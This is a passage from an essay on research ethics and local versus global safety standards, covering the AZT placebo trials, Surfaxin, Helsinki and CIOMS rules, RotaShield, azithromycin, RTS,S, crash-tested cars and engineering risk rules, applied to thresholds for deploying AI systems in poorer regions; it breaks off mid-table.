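The better treatment came from a trial called ACTG 076, which enrolled 477 pregnant women with HIV and gave them either AZT or a placebo. Women on the drug took it five times a day during pregnancy and intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. According to *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994), an estimated 8.3 per cent of babies in the AZT group had HIV at 18 months, compared with 25.5 per cent in the placebo group, a reduction of about two-thirds. The AZT regimen soon became the recommended treatment for all pregnant women with HIV in the United States.

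The regimen cost about $800 for each mother and baby. London's *Does Research Ethics Rest on a Mistake?* compares this with average health spending of $8 a head in the countries where the new trials took place. It also describes practical obstacles. Many women in these countries first saw a doctor late in pregnancy or gave birth at home, so they could not have taken the full course. They would also have had to use formula, because breast milk can carry HIV, but formula made with dirty water can kill a baby.

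American and foreign health agencies therefore looked for a shorter course. According to Public Citizen, an American consumer group, only one of 16 trials in developing countries gave AZT to every group of women, while both US-funded trials inside the United States gave all women an effective drug. In a letter to the US health secretary, the group estimated that up to 1,002 infant deaths were avoidable. That estimate uses women on AZT as the baseline for judging the placebo. Compared with having no trial, the placebo caused no extra deaths.

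Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen attacked the trials in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They wanted researchers to compare the short course with the 076 regimen instead of a placebo. Angell (1997) argued in an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, that a trial is ethical only when there is no good reason to think one treatment is better than the other, a state called equipoise. Doctors already knew that AZT worked, so she thought the control group should receive it.

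Angell compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed 412 poor black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and did not treat them even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had also said the men would probably have gone untreated anyway.

The same issue carried a Ugandan trial of drugs to prevent tuberculosis in people with HIV, in which some participants received a placebo. Angell thought the placebo was defensible if experts really doubted that the drugs would work, but she did not think the usual lack of preventive treatment in Uganda could justify it.

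Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed two of the American agencies behind the trials, replied two weeks later in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that a trial should look for something the local population could realistically use. Nobody had shown that the 076 regimen worked in these countries, and they thought a placebo group would show definitively whether a short course was safe and effective there. One worry was anaemia, which AZT can worsen and which was more common among the women in the new trials.

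They also quoted Edward Mbidde, who chaired the Uganda Cancer Institute's AIDS research committee. He described the Ugandan trials as "Ugandans conducting their study on their people for the good of their people". Carel IJsselmuiden, a critic of the trials, answered that Americans had conducted the Tuskegee study on Americans.

The first short-course results came from Bangkok in 1998. Women there had taken AZT tablets for the last few weeks of pregnancy and during labour, and their babies had taken none. In the full results, which *The Lancet* published in 1999, transmission was 9.4 per cent with the short course, half the 18.9 per cent with the placebo. The women did not breastfeed, so the trial did not show how well the course would work where most mothers did.

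Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* put the price of the short course at about a tenth of the 076 regimen's, which was still beyond most poor countries' health budgets. If both regimens had the same relative effect in Thailand as in their own trials, $80,000 worth of drugs would prevent about 13 infections by treating 100 women with the 076 regimen, or about 95 by treating 1,000 women with the short course.

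The placebo group also made the estimate more accurate. Without it, the researchers might have compared their 9.4 per cent transmission rate with the 25.5 per cent in the 076 placebo group and concluded that the short course cut transmission by 63 per cent. In *International Research Ethics*, Rid puts transmission without treatment at 15 to 45 per cent and sees this variation as the scientific reason for a placebo.

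Researchers could also learn something without giving anyone a placebo. Marc Lallemant ran a trial in Thailand that gave every woman AZT and compared shorter courses with longer ones, although the US National Institutes of Health had pressed him to include a placebo group. At the first interim analysis, 10.5 per cent of babies had HIV after the shortest course and 4.1 per cent after the longest, and the researchers stopped using the shortest. The trial showed how much worse a short course was than the best treatment, but not how much better it was than nothing, which a health ministry that could not afford the best treatment needed to know.

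### Four meanings of "standard of care"

London thinks the two sides often argued past each other because "standard of care" is ambiguous in two ways. It can refer to care in the country where the trial takes place or in leading hospitals anywhere in the world. In either case, it can mean the care patients actually receive (*de facto*) or the care informed experts judge they ought to receive (*de jure*). Combining the two distinctions gives four standards.

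| Reference point | What patients actually receive | What experts judge they ought to receive |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No treatment, so researchers may use a placebo. Many defenders of the trials held this view. | The best treatment that the local health system could provide and sustain. London holds this view. |
| Global | The 076 regimen, because hospitals in rich countries use it. Almost nobody defended this view. | The 076 regimen, because the evidence supports it. Angell, Lurie, Wolfe and IJsselmuiden held this view. |

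The American agencies belong mainly in the top left cell. In a passage that Angell quotes, they justified the placebo as a way to compare the short course with "the local standard of care". But Varmus and Satcher also argued that the trials answered a question that mattered locally, an argument Rid treats as separate. Mbidde relied on Uganda's own health priorities and ethics committees, so he does not fit neatly into any cell.

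The care that local patients actually receive is a problematic standard because it may be poor through neglect rather than lack of means. Tuskegee is the clearest example. Penicillin was available in Alabama, but officials withheld it from the men, so their care was far below what the local health system could have provided. Uganda's health system, by contrast, could not have provided the 076 regimen. On London's view, this difference lets us condemn the Tuskegee study without also condemning the AZT trials.

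The global expert standard has the opposite problem, because it rules out even the trial that Angell preferred. Researchers expected the short course to be better than a placebo but worse than the 076 regimen. Comparing the two treatments would mean knowingly giving some women the inferior one, which Angell said researchers must not do. London concludes that her rule would forbid anyone, including Ugandan researchers, from looking for a cheaper treatment they expected to be less effective. Poor countries would have to wait for the best treatment to become affordable or for their health systems to catch up.

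Critics reply that researchers should look for cheap treatments that are as good as the best ones, and that governments should push down drug prices and build clinics. Rid agrees that these things matter but sees no reason to stop looking for second-best treatments in the meantime, since they can save lives sooner.

London's standard is hard to define. Rid contrasts two attempts. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics used the care a country "endeavours to provide nationally", while UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, used the highest level of care attainable there. Rid suggests relying on a fair process for setting health priorities, or imagining one where none exists. Since the 076 regimen cost more than ten times the yearly health budget per person in most of these countries, such a process would probably have left it out. Researchers could then have used a placebo, unless a cheaper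 treatment had already proved effective.

### Surfaxin

The AZT researchers wanted a treatment that the participants' countries could use. Discovery Laboratories, an American company, had a different purpose in 2001 when it proposed to test Surfaxin, a drug for very premature babies. These babies often lack surfactant, a substance that lets the lungs take in oxygen, and many die without a replacement. Hospitals in rich countries already used about half a dozen replacements. The company planned to compare Surfaxin with a placebo in Latin American hospitals where babies had access to none of them.

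About 325 dangerously ill babies would have received the placebo. But the company offered to modernise the intensive care units, so even these babies would have had better care than usual. Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that "all the people in the trial would have been better off".

Critics objected that the company could not have run a placebo trial like this in the United States. The company mainly wanted approval to sell Surfaxin in rich countries, and it had not agreed to supply the drug to the host communities afterwards. Comparing Surfaxin with a placebo did not even serve that aim very well, because American doctors needed to know whether it was better than the surfactants they already had.

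Surfaxin is a harder case than AZT because the trial would have helped the babies in it while using their poor care to get evidence cheaply. Theorists of exploitation disagree about whether a deal that benefits both sides can be wrong. London's standard may not rule the trial out, since some local health systems may have been unable to afford surfactant. Rid therefore adds three conditions: the research must respond to local health needs, researchers must need the lower comparator for scientific reasons, and local communities must be involved. The AZT trials have a good claim to meet the first two, but the Surfaxin plan seems to fail both.

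Temple's defence also assumed that the babies would get nothing if the company could not use a placebo. The company eventually dropped the placebo and compared Surfaxin with existing surfactants, in a trial that still included Latin American hospitals. This suggests that a regulator should not assume a company will carry out a threat to leave, though one case cannot show how often companies respond to objections by offering better terms instead.

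### When the rules allow a lesser treatment

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known statement of research ethics. From 1975 it said that every trial patient, including those in a control group, should be assured of the "best proven" treatment. The 2000 revision required researchers to test new methods against the "best current" ones and allowed a placebo only where no proven method existed.

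The association then changed its position. According to Relias Media's *The debate over placebo controls continues*, it issued a note of clarification in October 2001 in response to "diverse interpretations and possible confusion". Its general assembly adopted the note in 2002. London thinks the note contradicted the rule it was supposed to explain, and that the lobbying behind it damaged the declaration's authority.

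The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes more detailed guidelines. Their default standard is slightly different, requiring an "established effective" treatment that need not be the best one. The table lists the conditions under which researchers may give a control group less than each text normally requires.

| Text | When a control group may receive less |
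|---|---|
| Helsinki, 2000 | Never, if a proven treatment exists. |
| Helsinki note, 2002 | There are compelling methodological reasons for a placebo, *or* the condition is minor and the placebo adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. |
| CIOMS, 2002 | Going without treatment causes at most temporary discomfort or delayed relief, *or* the established treatment would not give reliable results as a comparator and a placebo adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm. The commentary adds an exception for places where the established treatment is unavailable and likely to remain so. |
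| Helsinki, 2008 | There are compelling methodological reasons for a placebo *and* it carries no risk of serious or irreversible harm. |
| Helsinki, 2013 | The two conditions of 2008 apply, but they now cover any less effective treatment as well as placebos. The harm that counts is the additional risk from not receiving the best proven treatment. |
| CIOMS, 2016 | There are compelling scientific reasons for a placebo *and* going without the established treatment adds no more than a minor increase above minimal risk. |
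| Helsinki, 2024 | The two conditions of 2013 apply, with small changes of wording. |

The most important change was from "or" to "and" in 2008. Under the 2002 note, a good methodological reason was enough to justify a placebo, even if people in the control group might die. Since 2008 the declaration has also required that they face no risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is both, so the AZT placebo groups could have passed under the 2002 note but would fail under the later versions. The 2013 text also specifies that harm is measured against the best proven treatment, not against what patients would otherwise have received.

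The CIOMS guidelines make more allowance for local conditions. The exception in the 2002 commentary closely matches the AZT trials, because it covers research to find an alternative for people who cannot get the established treatment. The 2016 commentary discusses the same situation but calls the use of placebos there controversial. It tells local ethics committees to check that the trial would meet the country's needs and that there are plans to put a successful treatment into use.

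While CIOMS was drafting its 2002 text, Public Citizen complained that researchers would be able to choose whichever code suited them, which it called "document shopping". Others thought the 2000 declaration was too strict. *In the Literature* (2001), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, describes a middle position taken by Harold Shapiro and Eric Meslin of the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission. They thought researchers should normally give the control group an established, effective treatment, even if it was unavailable in the host country, but that the declaration's requirement to use the best current treatment might be too rigid. Public Citizen's *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries* criticised the commission for avoiding "the tough calls".

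Some critics still find the later versions too permissive. *Unethical placebo controls* (2017), from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, objects that a depressed patient may be given a placebo even though effective treatments exist. This objection applies in rich countries as well as poor ones, so it is an objection to withholding treatment at all rather than to using a local baseline.

### From drug trials to AI deployment

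Even if researchers must give a control group in a poor country the best proven treatment, it does not follow that a developer may not sell that country a second-rate diagnostic system. A trial withholds a known treatment from some people to learn something, while a deployment offers a tool to everyone it covers. The James Lind Library makes a related point about trials, calling placebos a "false ethical trigger" because the ethical issue is whether researchers withhold an effective therapy. When clinics in Region H adopt the system that causes 8 harms per million cases instead of 20, they withhold nothing from patients, unless a better system is within their reach.

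The two sides in the AZT dispute also largely agreed about deployment. Both wanted poor countries to have a cheaper regimen than the one used in American hospitals, even though it would probably be less effective. They disagreed about how to test it. Prescribing the short course in the United States would have given patients worse care than they could easily have had, but in a country with no other treatment it would have halved the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. The case therefore gives some support to local thresholds for AI.

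That support is weaker for robotaxis and policing algorithms, which can hurt people who were not in danger before. When the short course of AZT fails to stop an infection, the baby is usually no worse off than without it, so the AZT trials are a closer precedent for a diagnostic tool in a place where people previously could not get a diagnosis.

A developer cannot rely on the exceptions in the research rules either. Those exceptions depend on the need for a scientific answer, and they cover a limited number of people who have consented to a trial that an ethics committee has approved. A commercial system may run for years on patients who have given no such consent. To accept a lower standard for these patients, a regulator needs evidence that they will benefit, because a gain in knowledge is not enough.

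London's distinctions do apply to AI, because a regulator that refers to "the local baseline" must specify whether it means the actual record or an attainable one. Suppose clinicians in Region H cause 20 harms per million cases but would cause only 12 if the ministry filled the posts it already has money for. With *k* = 1, the limit is 20 on the actual record and 12 on the attainable one. The system that causes 8 harms passes under both limits. A system that causes 15 passes only on the actual record, and approving it would reward the ministry for leaving the posts empty. Regulators would still have to decide what is attainable, which is as hard for staffing as it was for drugs.

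The Surfaxin case is a reason to ask what a deployment is for. A developer might release an early version in Region H mainly to collect data for a product it will sell in Region L. The 2002 CIOMS guidelines require research in poor communities to respond to local health needs, and any resulting product to be reasonably available there afterwards. A ministry could set similar terms before letting a developer use its patients' data, such as a licence for the finished product at a price its clinics can afford.

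The argument over where to test a treatment also applies to software. Angell thought the safest assumption was that people everywhere respond similarly to the same treatment. London replies that even if they do, a regimen can fail where women reach a clinic too late to start it. An AI system can also fail because patients arrive too late, even if the local scanners and diseases match those in its tests.

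Some deployments do withhold care. If a hospital replaces its clinicians with a system that performs worse, patients lose care they had, which puts them in a position close to that of a control group. A ministry that introduces a useful system in some districts and deliberately makes others wait as a comparison is running a trial, even if it doesn't call it one. *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* argues that human rights law, including the core of the right to health, sets a minimum standard of care for control groups that researchers may not trade away for other benefits. A rule like this would require the ministry to keep providing essential care in the waiting districts until the new system arrived.

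## Case history: vaccines, drugs and cars held to different standards in different countries

In October 1999 the American company Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, because it sometimes caused a dangerous bowel blockage. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States and hundreds of thousands elsewhere, so the risk of a blockage, which seemed too high to American doctors, seemed small compared with the risk from the disease in poorer countries. Health agencies and companies have also accepted different risks in different places for an antibiotic, a malaria vaccine and cars.

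### RotaShield

Almost every child in the world catches rotavirus by age five. It causes diarrhoea and vomiting, which doctors can usually treat by replacing lost fluids. In 2006, VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* put the toll at 600,000 deaths a year, mostly in developing countries, where about 1 in 200 infected children died.

American regulators approved the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield in August 1998. Within a year, doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into itself. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and a CDC study estimated the risk at 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 9,500 vaccinated infants. The Canadian bioethicist Charles Weijer argued that it was "imperialistic to transfer this standard of care" to countries where 1 child in 200 died of rotavirus. He calculated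 that, at worst, the vaccine would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year.

The United States had about 4 million births a year and roughly 5 rotavirus deaths per million children. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports that RotaShield prevented about 80 per cent of severe illness, so vaccinating a million infants would have prevented about 4 of those deaths. At the higher CDC estimate, it would also have caused 222 bowel obstructions. Fewer than 1 per cent of these are fatal in industrialised countries, according to *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012).

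Nobody had tested RotaShield's effectiveness in Africa or Asia, where oral vaccines often work less well, so suppose it would have prevented only half of rotavirus deaths there. Patel and colleagues assume that a quarter of bowel obstructions in Africa are fatal, about twice the rate doctors have reported.

| Deaths per million vaccinated infants | United States | High-mortality country |
|---|---|---|
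| From rotavirus, without the vaccine | 5 | 5,000 |
| Prevented by the vaccine | 4 | 2,500 |
| Caused by the vaccine | about 2 | about 56 |
| Net lives saved | about 2 | about 2,440 |

On these figures the vaccine saves lives in both countries. The American decision makes sense only if a death the vaccine causes counts for more than one it prevents, or if the obstructions matter even when the child survives. A regulator that gave each death caused ten times the weight of a death prevented would refuse the vaccine in the United States (a weighted 20 deaths caused against 4 prevented) and approve it in the high-mortality country (560 against 2,500). It would reach different decisions in the two countries while applying the same rule and valuing every child's life equally.

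The missing trials were a real gap, but even with the tenfold weight, the vaccine would have needed to prevent only about 11 per cent of rotavirus deaths in the high-mortality country to do more good than harm. A health ministry would still have wanted to know whether the vaccine worked well enough to be worth the money.

Governments in poorer countries did not side with Weijer. According to the *2006 Pediatric Bioethics Conference* from Seattle Children's, their policymakers reasoned that if a vaccine was not good enough for American children, it was not good enough for theirs. Ross, an ethicist, called this reasoning faulty because it ignored how many children the disease killed in each country and how easily doctors could treat it. Wyeth then stopped making the vaccine, so no government could later choose to use it. The American decision had much the same effect as an international rule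 requiring a uniform threshold, though no such rule existed.

*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* describes the withdrawal as prudent in the United States but argues that the failure to test and use the vaccine elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not recommend other rotavirus vaccines for all children until 2009. Between 4.5 and 6 million children probably died of rotavirus in the ten years between the withdrawal and that recommendation. Patel and colleagues estimate that giving a vaccine alongside routine childhood injections prevents about a third of rotavirus deaths, which would have been 1.5 to 2 million over that period.

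The real loss was probably much smaller, because many countries would not have had the vaccine. In January 1999, before any safety problem was known, MIT Technology Review's *Science Triumphs, Market Fails* (1999) warned that much of the world would not be able to afford the vaccine. By 2012, six years after the replacements went on sale, only about 30 countries had introduced them.

Refusing RotaShield led to safer vaccines. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline each tested a new vaccine on more than 60,000 infants to rule out a similar risk. Later studies in high- and middle-income countries found 1 to 6 extra obstructions per 100,000 infants, according to *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines*, compared with 11 to 22 for RotaShield. Data from seven African countries showed no significant increase.

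In the table's high-mortality country, a vaccine with 6 obstructions per 100,000 would cause about 15 deaths per million infants instead of 56. That saves 41 lives per million, but about 2,440 per million are lost in a year with no vaccine. If the two vaccines prevented rotavirus equally well, the country would have to use the safer one for about 60 years to make up for the lives lost by waiting one year for it.

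### Age limits and the local balance

WHO at first required infants to receive the first dose of the new rotavirus vaccines before 15 weeks of age and the last before 32 weeks, because bowel obstruction becomes more common after three months even without a vaccine. In countries where children are often vaccinated late, these limits excluded many of those most likely to die of rotavirus.

Patel and colleagues modelled 158 low- and middle-income countries and estimated that lifting the limits would prevent 47,200 more rotavirus deaths a year and cause 294 more deaths from bowel obstruction, or 154 lives saved for each life lost. With pessimistic assumptions about both the vaccine's effectiveness and risk, the ratio fell to 24. In April 2012 WHO's vaccine advisers stopped recommending that every country use the limits and supported removing them where the benefits outweighed the risk.

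| Countries | Extra rotavirus deaths prevented | Extra obstruction deaths caused | Lives saved per life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low child mortality | 4,500 | 18 | 247 |
| High child mortality, Africa | 20,600 | 116 | 167 |
| High child mortality, Asia | 21,400 | 157 | 133 |

(The model left out the richest countries, which have less than 0.1 per cent of rotavirus deaths. The ratios are medians from 2,000 simulations.)

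Vaccination saves far more lives in the African countries than in those with low child mortality, but it also causes more deaths for each life saved. Vaccines prevented 97 per cent of the most severe illness in babies under one in Latin American trials but only 67 per cent in trials in Africa and Asia. The model also assumes that an obstruction is five times as likely to kill a child in Africa as in a country with low child mortality, where surgery is easier to get. A diagnostic AI system could have the same problem in Region H. A missed tumour does more harm if no second doctor will see the patient, so *r* may rise along with *b*.

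A vaccine's ratio of benefit to harm can stay nearly the same even when the disease becomes less deadly. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* (Clark, Tate and colleagues, 2019) updated a 2012 model after estimates of rotavirus deaths without vaccination had fallen from about 450,000 a year to 200,000. It estimated that three doses without age limits would prevent about 74,000 deaths and cause 201, compared with no vaccination, a ratio of 369. The same comparison in the 2012 model gives 203,000 deaths prevented and 547 caused, a ratio of 371. The ratio barely changed because the estimates of deaths prevented and deaths caused both fell by a little under two-thirds.

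### Azithromycin for children who are not ill

WHO wrote the local death rate into its recommendation for azithromycin, a common antibiotic. In several African trials, health workers gave the drug to all young children in a community, whether or not they were ill. In an Ethiopian trial meant to control trachoma, an eye infection, child mortality in treated communities was half that in untreated ones.

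*Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of MORDOR, a larger trial that compared two doses a year with a placebo in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. Deaths among children under five were 13.5 per cent lower with azithromycin than with the placebo overall, and 18.1 per cent lower in Niger, the only one of the three countries where the difference was statistically significant.

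WHO (2020) advised against making mass azithromycin treatment of young children a universal policy, but told countries in sub-Saharan Africa to consider it for babies aged 1 to 11 months where more than 60 of every 1,000 children die before their first birthday, or more than 80 before their fifth. Governments that adopt it must also monitor deaths, side effects and antibiotic resistance, and strengthen other services that keep children alive.

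Resistance is the main risk. In some of the studies WHO reviewed, up to 80 per cent of samples of one pneumonia-causing bacterium resisted the drug shortly after repeated rounds. In Ethiopia the figure fell to about 20 per cent one to two years after the rounds stopped. WHO argued that it would be unethical to withhold potentially life-saving antibiotics from people in poor, high-mortality places because of a future harm that nobody could yet measure. It also judged that families would care more about child survival than about resistance, but based this on its experts' experience.

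The benefit does not start at the cut-off of 80 deaths per 1,000 births. *Mass Drug Administration of Azithromycin to Reduce Child Mortality* puts Tanzania's rate at 54, about ten times the average in rich countries but below the cut-off. If the drug cut deaths by 13.5 per cent everywhere, it would prevent at most 11 deaths per 1,000 births at the cut-off and 7 in Tanzania. A sharp line between the two is easier to defend if the drug cuts deaths by a larger percentage where more children die. There was some sign of this in MORDOR, but researchers still do not know how the drug prevents deaths.

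Azithromycin may make up for missing care. *Mass drug administration trials of azithromycin* (Kong and So, 2025) notes that in 2014 only 13 per cent of infants in Niger had received all three doses of a pneumonia vaccine, compared with 87 per cent in Malawi and 93 per cent in Tanzania. It adds that WHO did not say whether its cut-offs apply to a country, a region or a district, although death rates vary widely within countries.

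Newer trials have cast doubt on the recommendation even where mortality is high. In *Mass Azithromycin Provision for Infants in Mali and Survival*, 149,201 babies aged 1 to 11 months received at least one dose of azithromycin or a placebo. The death rate per 1,000 person-years was 11.9 with the placebo, 11.8 with azithromycin twice a year and 11.3 with azithromycin every three months. These differences could easily be due to chance. A trial in Burkina Faso, *Integration of azithromycin mass administration to 1–11-month-old children*, also found no benefit, with 2.6 deaths per 1,000 person-years on the drug and 2.5 on the placebo.

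The AVENIR trial in Niger found 14 per cent fewer deaths where every child under five received the antibiotic, but no significant benefit where only babies did. WHO had chosen the narrow age group partly to limit how many people took the drug, and that choice may have removed the benefit. WHO (2026) announced in April that experts would meet that summer to update the guideline.

The newest evidence on resistance is more reassuring. *Analysis of antimicrobial resistance in the LAKANA trial of azithromycin administration* found that two doses a year did not increase resistance to this type of antibiotic in the Mali trial, though the researchers could not rule out a small increase with four. But even a small risk is hard to justify if a treatment saves nobody. A high local death rate makes a large benefit possible, but only a trial can show that the benefit is real.

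### Two meanings of "double standard"

*Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* (Alasmar, Kong and colleagues, 2022) reports on 35 interviews with researchers, funders, ethicists and others involved in mass drug administration trials. Interviewees repeatedly raised concerns about an "ethical double standard", but they used the phrase for opposite complaints.

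Some people said that health agencies were giving African children a treatment that nobody would propose for New York or Paris. One bioethicist said nobody would do it in New York mainly because the city has alternatives. A funder said more bluntly that poverty kills these children and "we don't have an anti-poverty pill".

Others thought that opposing the treatment was the double standard. One researcher complained that people in rich countries demand antibiotics for "every little ear pain" but cite resistance to object when children in Niger receive them. On this view, the objectors expect poor families to give up a drug that might save their children so that it keeps working for everyone else.

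Another bioethicist accepted that a higher risk was reasonable where child mortality was 25 times as high, but felt it was almost wrong for an outsider to have an opinion on the right level. Almost half of the interviewees were investigators and only two were local community members, so the study provides little evidence about what parents in Niger would choose.

### A European opinion on a vaccine for Africa

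Under a procedure called EU-M4all, a company can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for an opinion on a medicine meant for use outside the European Union. The agency applies its usual scientific standards to the evidence, but it weighs the benefits and risks for the people who will use the medicine. WHO takes part, and experts from the countries concerned can join in. Each country still decides whether to license the medicine.

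The malaria vaccine RTS,S received a favourable opinion in July 2015. In a large trial in seven African countries, four doses prevented about a third of malaria cases over roughly four years in children who started the course between 5 and 17 months old. This is modest for a vaccine, but it prevents many cases in places where children catch malaria repeatedly. A child who never leaves Europe would gain almost nothing from the vaccine, so even a rare side effect would outweigh the benefit.

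The trial also found that meningitis was more common among vaccinated children and that more vaccinated girls died than unvaccinated girls, though both findings could have been due to chance. WHO therefore asked for pilot programmes before wider use. These began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. WHO recommended wider use in October 2021, after the pilots did not confirm the concerns.

EU-M4all resembles a floor-plus-local rule, except that its floor is set on the quality of evidence rather than the amount of risk. Region H could similarly require the trials of a diagnostic system that Region L would demand, then compare the results with its own clinicians' record. This would avoid the weakness of the RotaShield case, where poorer countries had no trials of their own to rely on.

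### Cars without airbags

Global NCAP, a British charity, crash-tests cars and rates them from zero to five stars. In 2014 it tested the basic versions of five small cars popular in India, including the Tata Nano and the Volkswagen Polo. None had airbags, and all five scored zero for protecting adults. Volkswagen then made two airbags standard on the Indian Polo, and that version scored four stars.

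In 2016 Global NCAP, its partner Latin NCAP and an American insurers' institute crashed a Nissan Tsuru, then among the cheapest cars in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa, the company's cheapest car in the United States. The Tsuru had no airbags and its cabin collapsed around the dummy, while the Versa's cabin held. Nissan had announced shortly before the test that it would stop making the Tsuru. In 2018 the Nissan Hardbody, a pickup truck sold in South Africa, scored zero in a crash test. Campaigners called selling such cars a double standard.

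Manufacturers could answer that the cars were legal and that extra safety would make them too expensive for poorer buyers. This defence is stronger for the Nano than for the Polo. Ratan Tata said he had the idea for the Nano after seeing families on a single scooter. If its buyers would otherwise have ridden scooters, even a zero-star car may have made them safer. Crash tests can't show whether it did, because stars measure protection in a set crash, not deaths on the road. Volkswagen, by contrast, already made a Polo with airbags and showed that it could sell the car in India with airbags as standard.

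The company can say that Indian buyers chose the cheaper Polo over one with airbags, but few of them could have known how badly it would do in a crash until someone outside the company tested it, and their passengers had no say. India later required cars to pass crash tests before they could be sold, starting with new models in October 2017.

### Four tests for a lower standard

People defend some of these differences and condemn others, depending partly on whether the seller is holding back a safer version, whether the people who bear the risk also get the benefit, who decides, and whether anyone checks for harm once the product is in use.

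| Case | Safer version held back? | Who bears the risk | Who decides | Checks on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield in poorer countries | No, none was on sale until 2006 | The vaccinated infants, who are also protected | Governments, until Wyeth stopped production | Difficult where few hospitals could detect or treat a blocked bowel |
| Azithromycin | No, but vaccines may do some of the same work | Treated children, and anyone who later needs the drug | Governments, using WHO's cut-offs | WHO requires them |
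| RTS,S | No | The vaccinated children, who are also protected | African governments, after the EMA's opinion | Pilots in three countries |
| Basic Polo in India | Yes | Drivers who saved money, and passengers who had no choice | Volkswagen, within weak local law | Outside crash tests, after the car was on sale |

The first question seems to matter most. Much of the dispute over the AZT trials was also about this question, with critics objecting to withholding a drug that already worked. But we can't tell from these cases how much each question matters on its own, because the basic Polo does badly on all four.

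A good answer to the first question is not enough either. Nobody was withholding a safer antibiotic, yet experts still disagree about azithromycin, partly because resistant bacteria can spread to people who never took the drug.

Monitoring is harder to carry out than to require. Kong and So found details of resistance monitoring for only 16 of 30 azithromycin trials, and a health ministry's routine programme is likely to have less money for monitoring than a trial does. Region H needs a diagnostic system because it has too few clinicians, and the same shortage may make it the least able to check the system's results and count its errors.

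Suppose the developer in the earlier example supplies Region L with the version that causes 6 harms per million cases and Region H with the one that causes 8. It would be doing what Volkswagen did with the Polo, but with less excuse, because every airbag costs money and copying software costs almost nothing. It could still defend this if the better version needs much more computing power or a newer scanner. If 8 harms per million is the lowest rate anyone can offer, the case is closer to that of RotaShield.

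The answer to the first question can also change. Until 2006 a country could have defended using RotaShield because there was no alternative, but the defence would have weakened once two safer vaccines were on sale and affordable, which took seven years. AI developers release new versions every few months, so a ministry can set a much shorter deadline for replacing the version that causes 8 harms.

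## Rules in force: what regulators compare automated systems with

Health agencies and companies dealt with RotaShield and the Polo one product at a time. For automated driving and medical AI, regulators are now writing down in advance what a system has to beat. These rules are good evidence of what officials will adopt, but most are too new to show whether they have made anyone safer. The most detailed ones cover cars and draw on rules engineers already used for railways and industrial plants.

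### Three engineering rules

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, which makes it a relative threshold with *k* = 1. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it slightly more strictly, requiring the new system to be safer than the old one. Because the comparison is overall, a system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for it in others. The earlier diagnostic system that was safer for adults but not for children would pass.

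The European Union has applied a similar idea to its railways. Its first common safety targets were meant to keep safety from falling in any member state, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex. Because their safety records differed, countries received different reference values. In the second set of targets, Slovenia's value for harm to bystanders and others outside the main risk groups was six times the Czech Republic's.

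MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which in rich countries is the rate for older children. The usual version puts this at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. It assumes that a person may be exposed to 20 technical systems and allows each one a twentieth of that rate, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. Global Railway Review describes MEM as a limit on the risk to an individual.

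The rate of road deaths in the US is far above that limit. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, quotes a figure of 11 deaths per 100,000 people in 2019. Automated cars that replaced every human driver would therefore have to be 11 times as safe to meet the limit. They would have to be about 25 times as safe in Wyoming, where the rate was 25.4, but only about three times as safe in Washington DC, where it was 3.3. GAMAB would require them only to be at least as safe as the existing traffic in either place.

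The MEM limit is the same everywhere if everyone uses the standard figure. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists MEM among the rules whose benchmark can be based on statistics from the target market. In a country where older children die four times as often, the recalculated limit would be four times as high, even if local drivers were excellent.

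ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British law. In the Edwards case of 1949, a judge held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with what averting it would take. The International Railway Safety Council's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) notes that this comparison is not simple, because risk and cost are measured in different units.

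British regulators combine the cost test with fixed limits. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, an operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. If the risk is already very low, it is usually enough to follow current good practice. For members of the public, a yearly risk of death is usually considered intolerable above 1 in 10,000 and very low below 1 in a million, and the cost test applies between these limits. A document from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, adds that the limits can differ between industries.

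ALARP does not require less of a developer because the local human record is poor, but it can require less where money is short. Suppose each harm is a death, each region has a million cases a year, and an upgrade would cut the diagnostic system's rate from 8 harms per million cases to 6. The upgrade would save two lives a year in each region. This benefit is worth $400,000 a year in Region H and $10 million in Region L, at the two values of a statistical life used earlier. If a regulator calls a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the developer must spend up to $1.2 million a year in Region H and up to $30 million in Region L. An upgrade that costs $5 million a year would be compulsory only in Region L.

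| Rule | What the limit depends on | Effect of a worse local human record |
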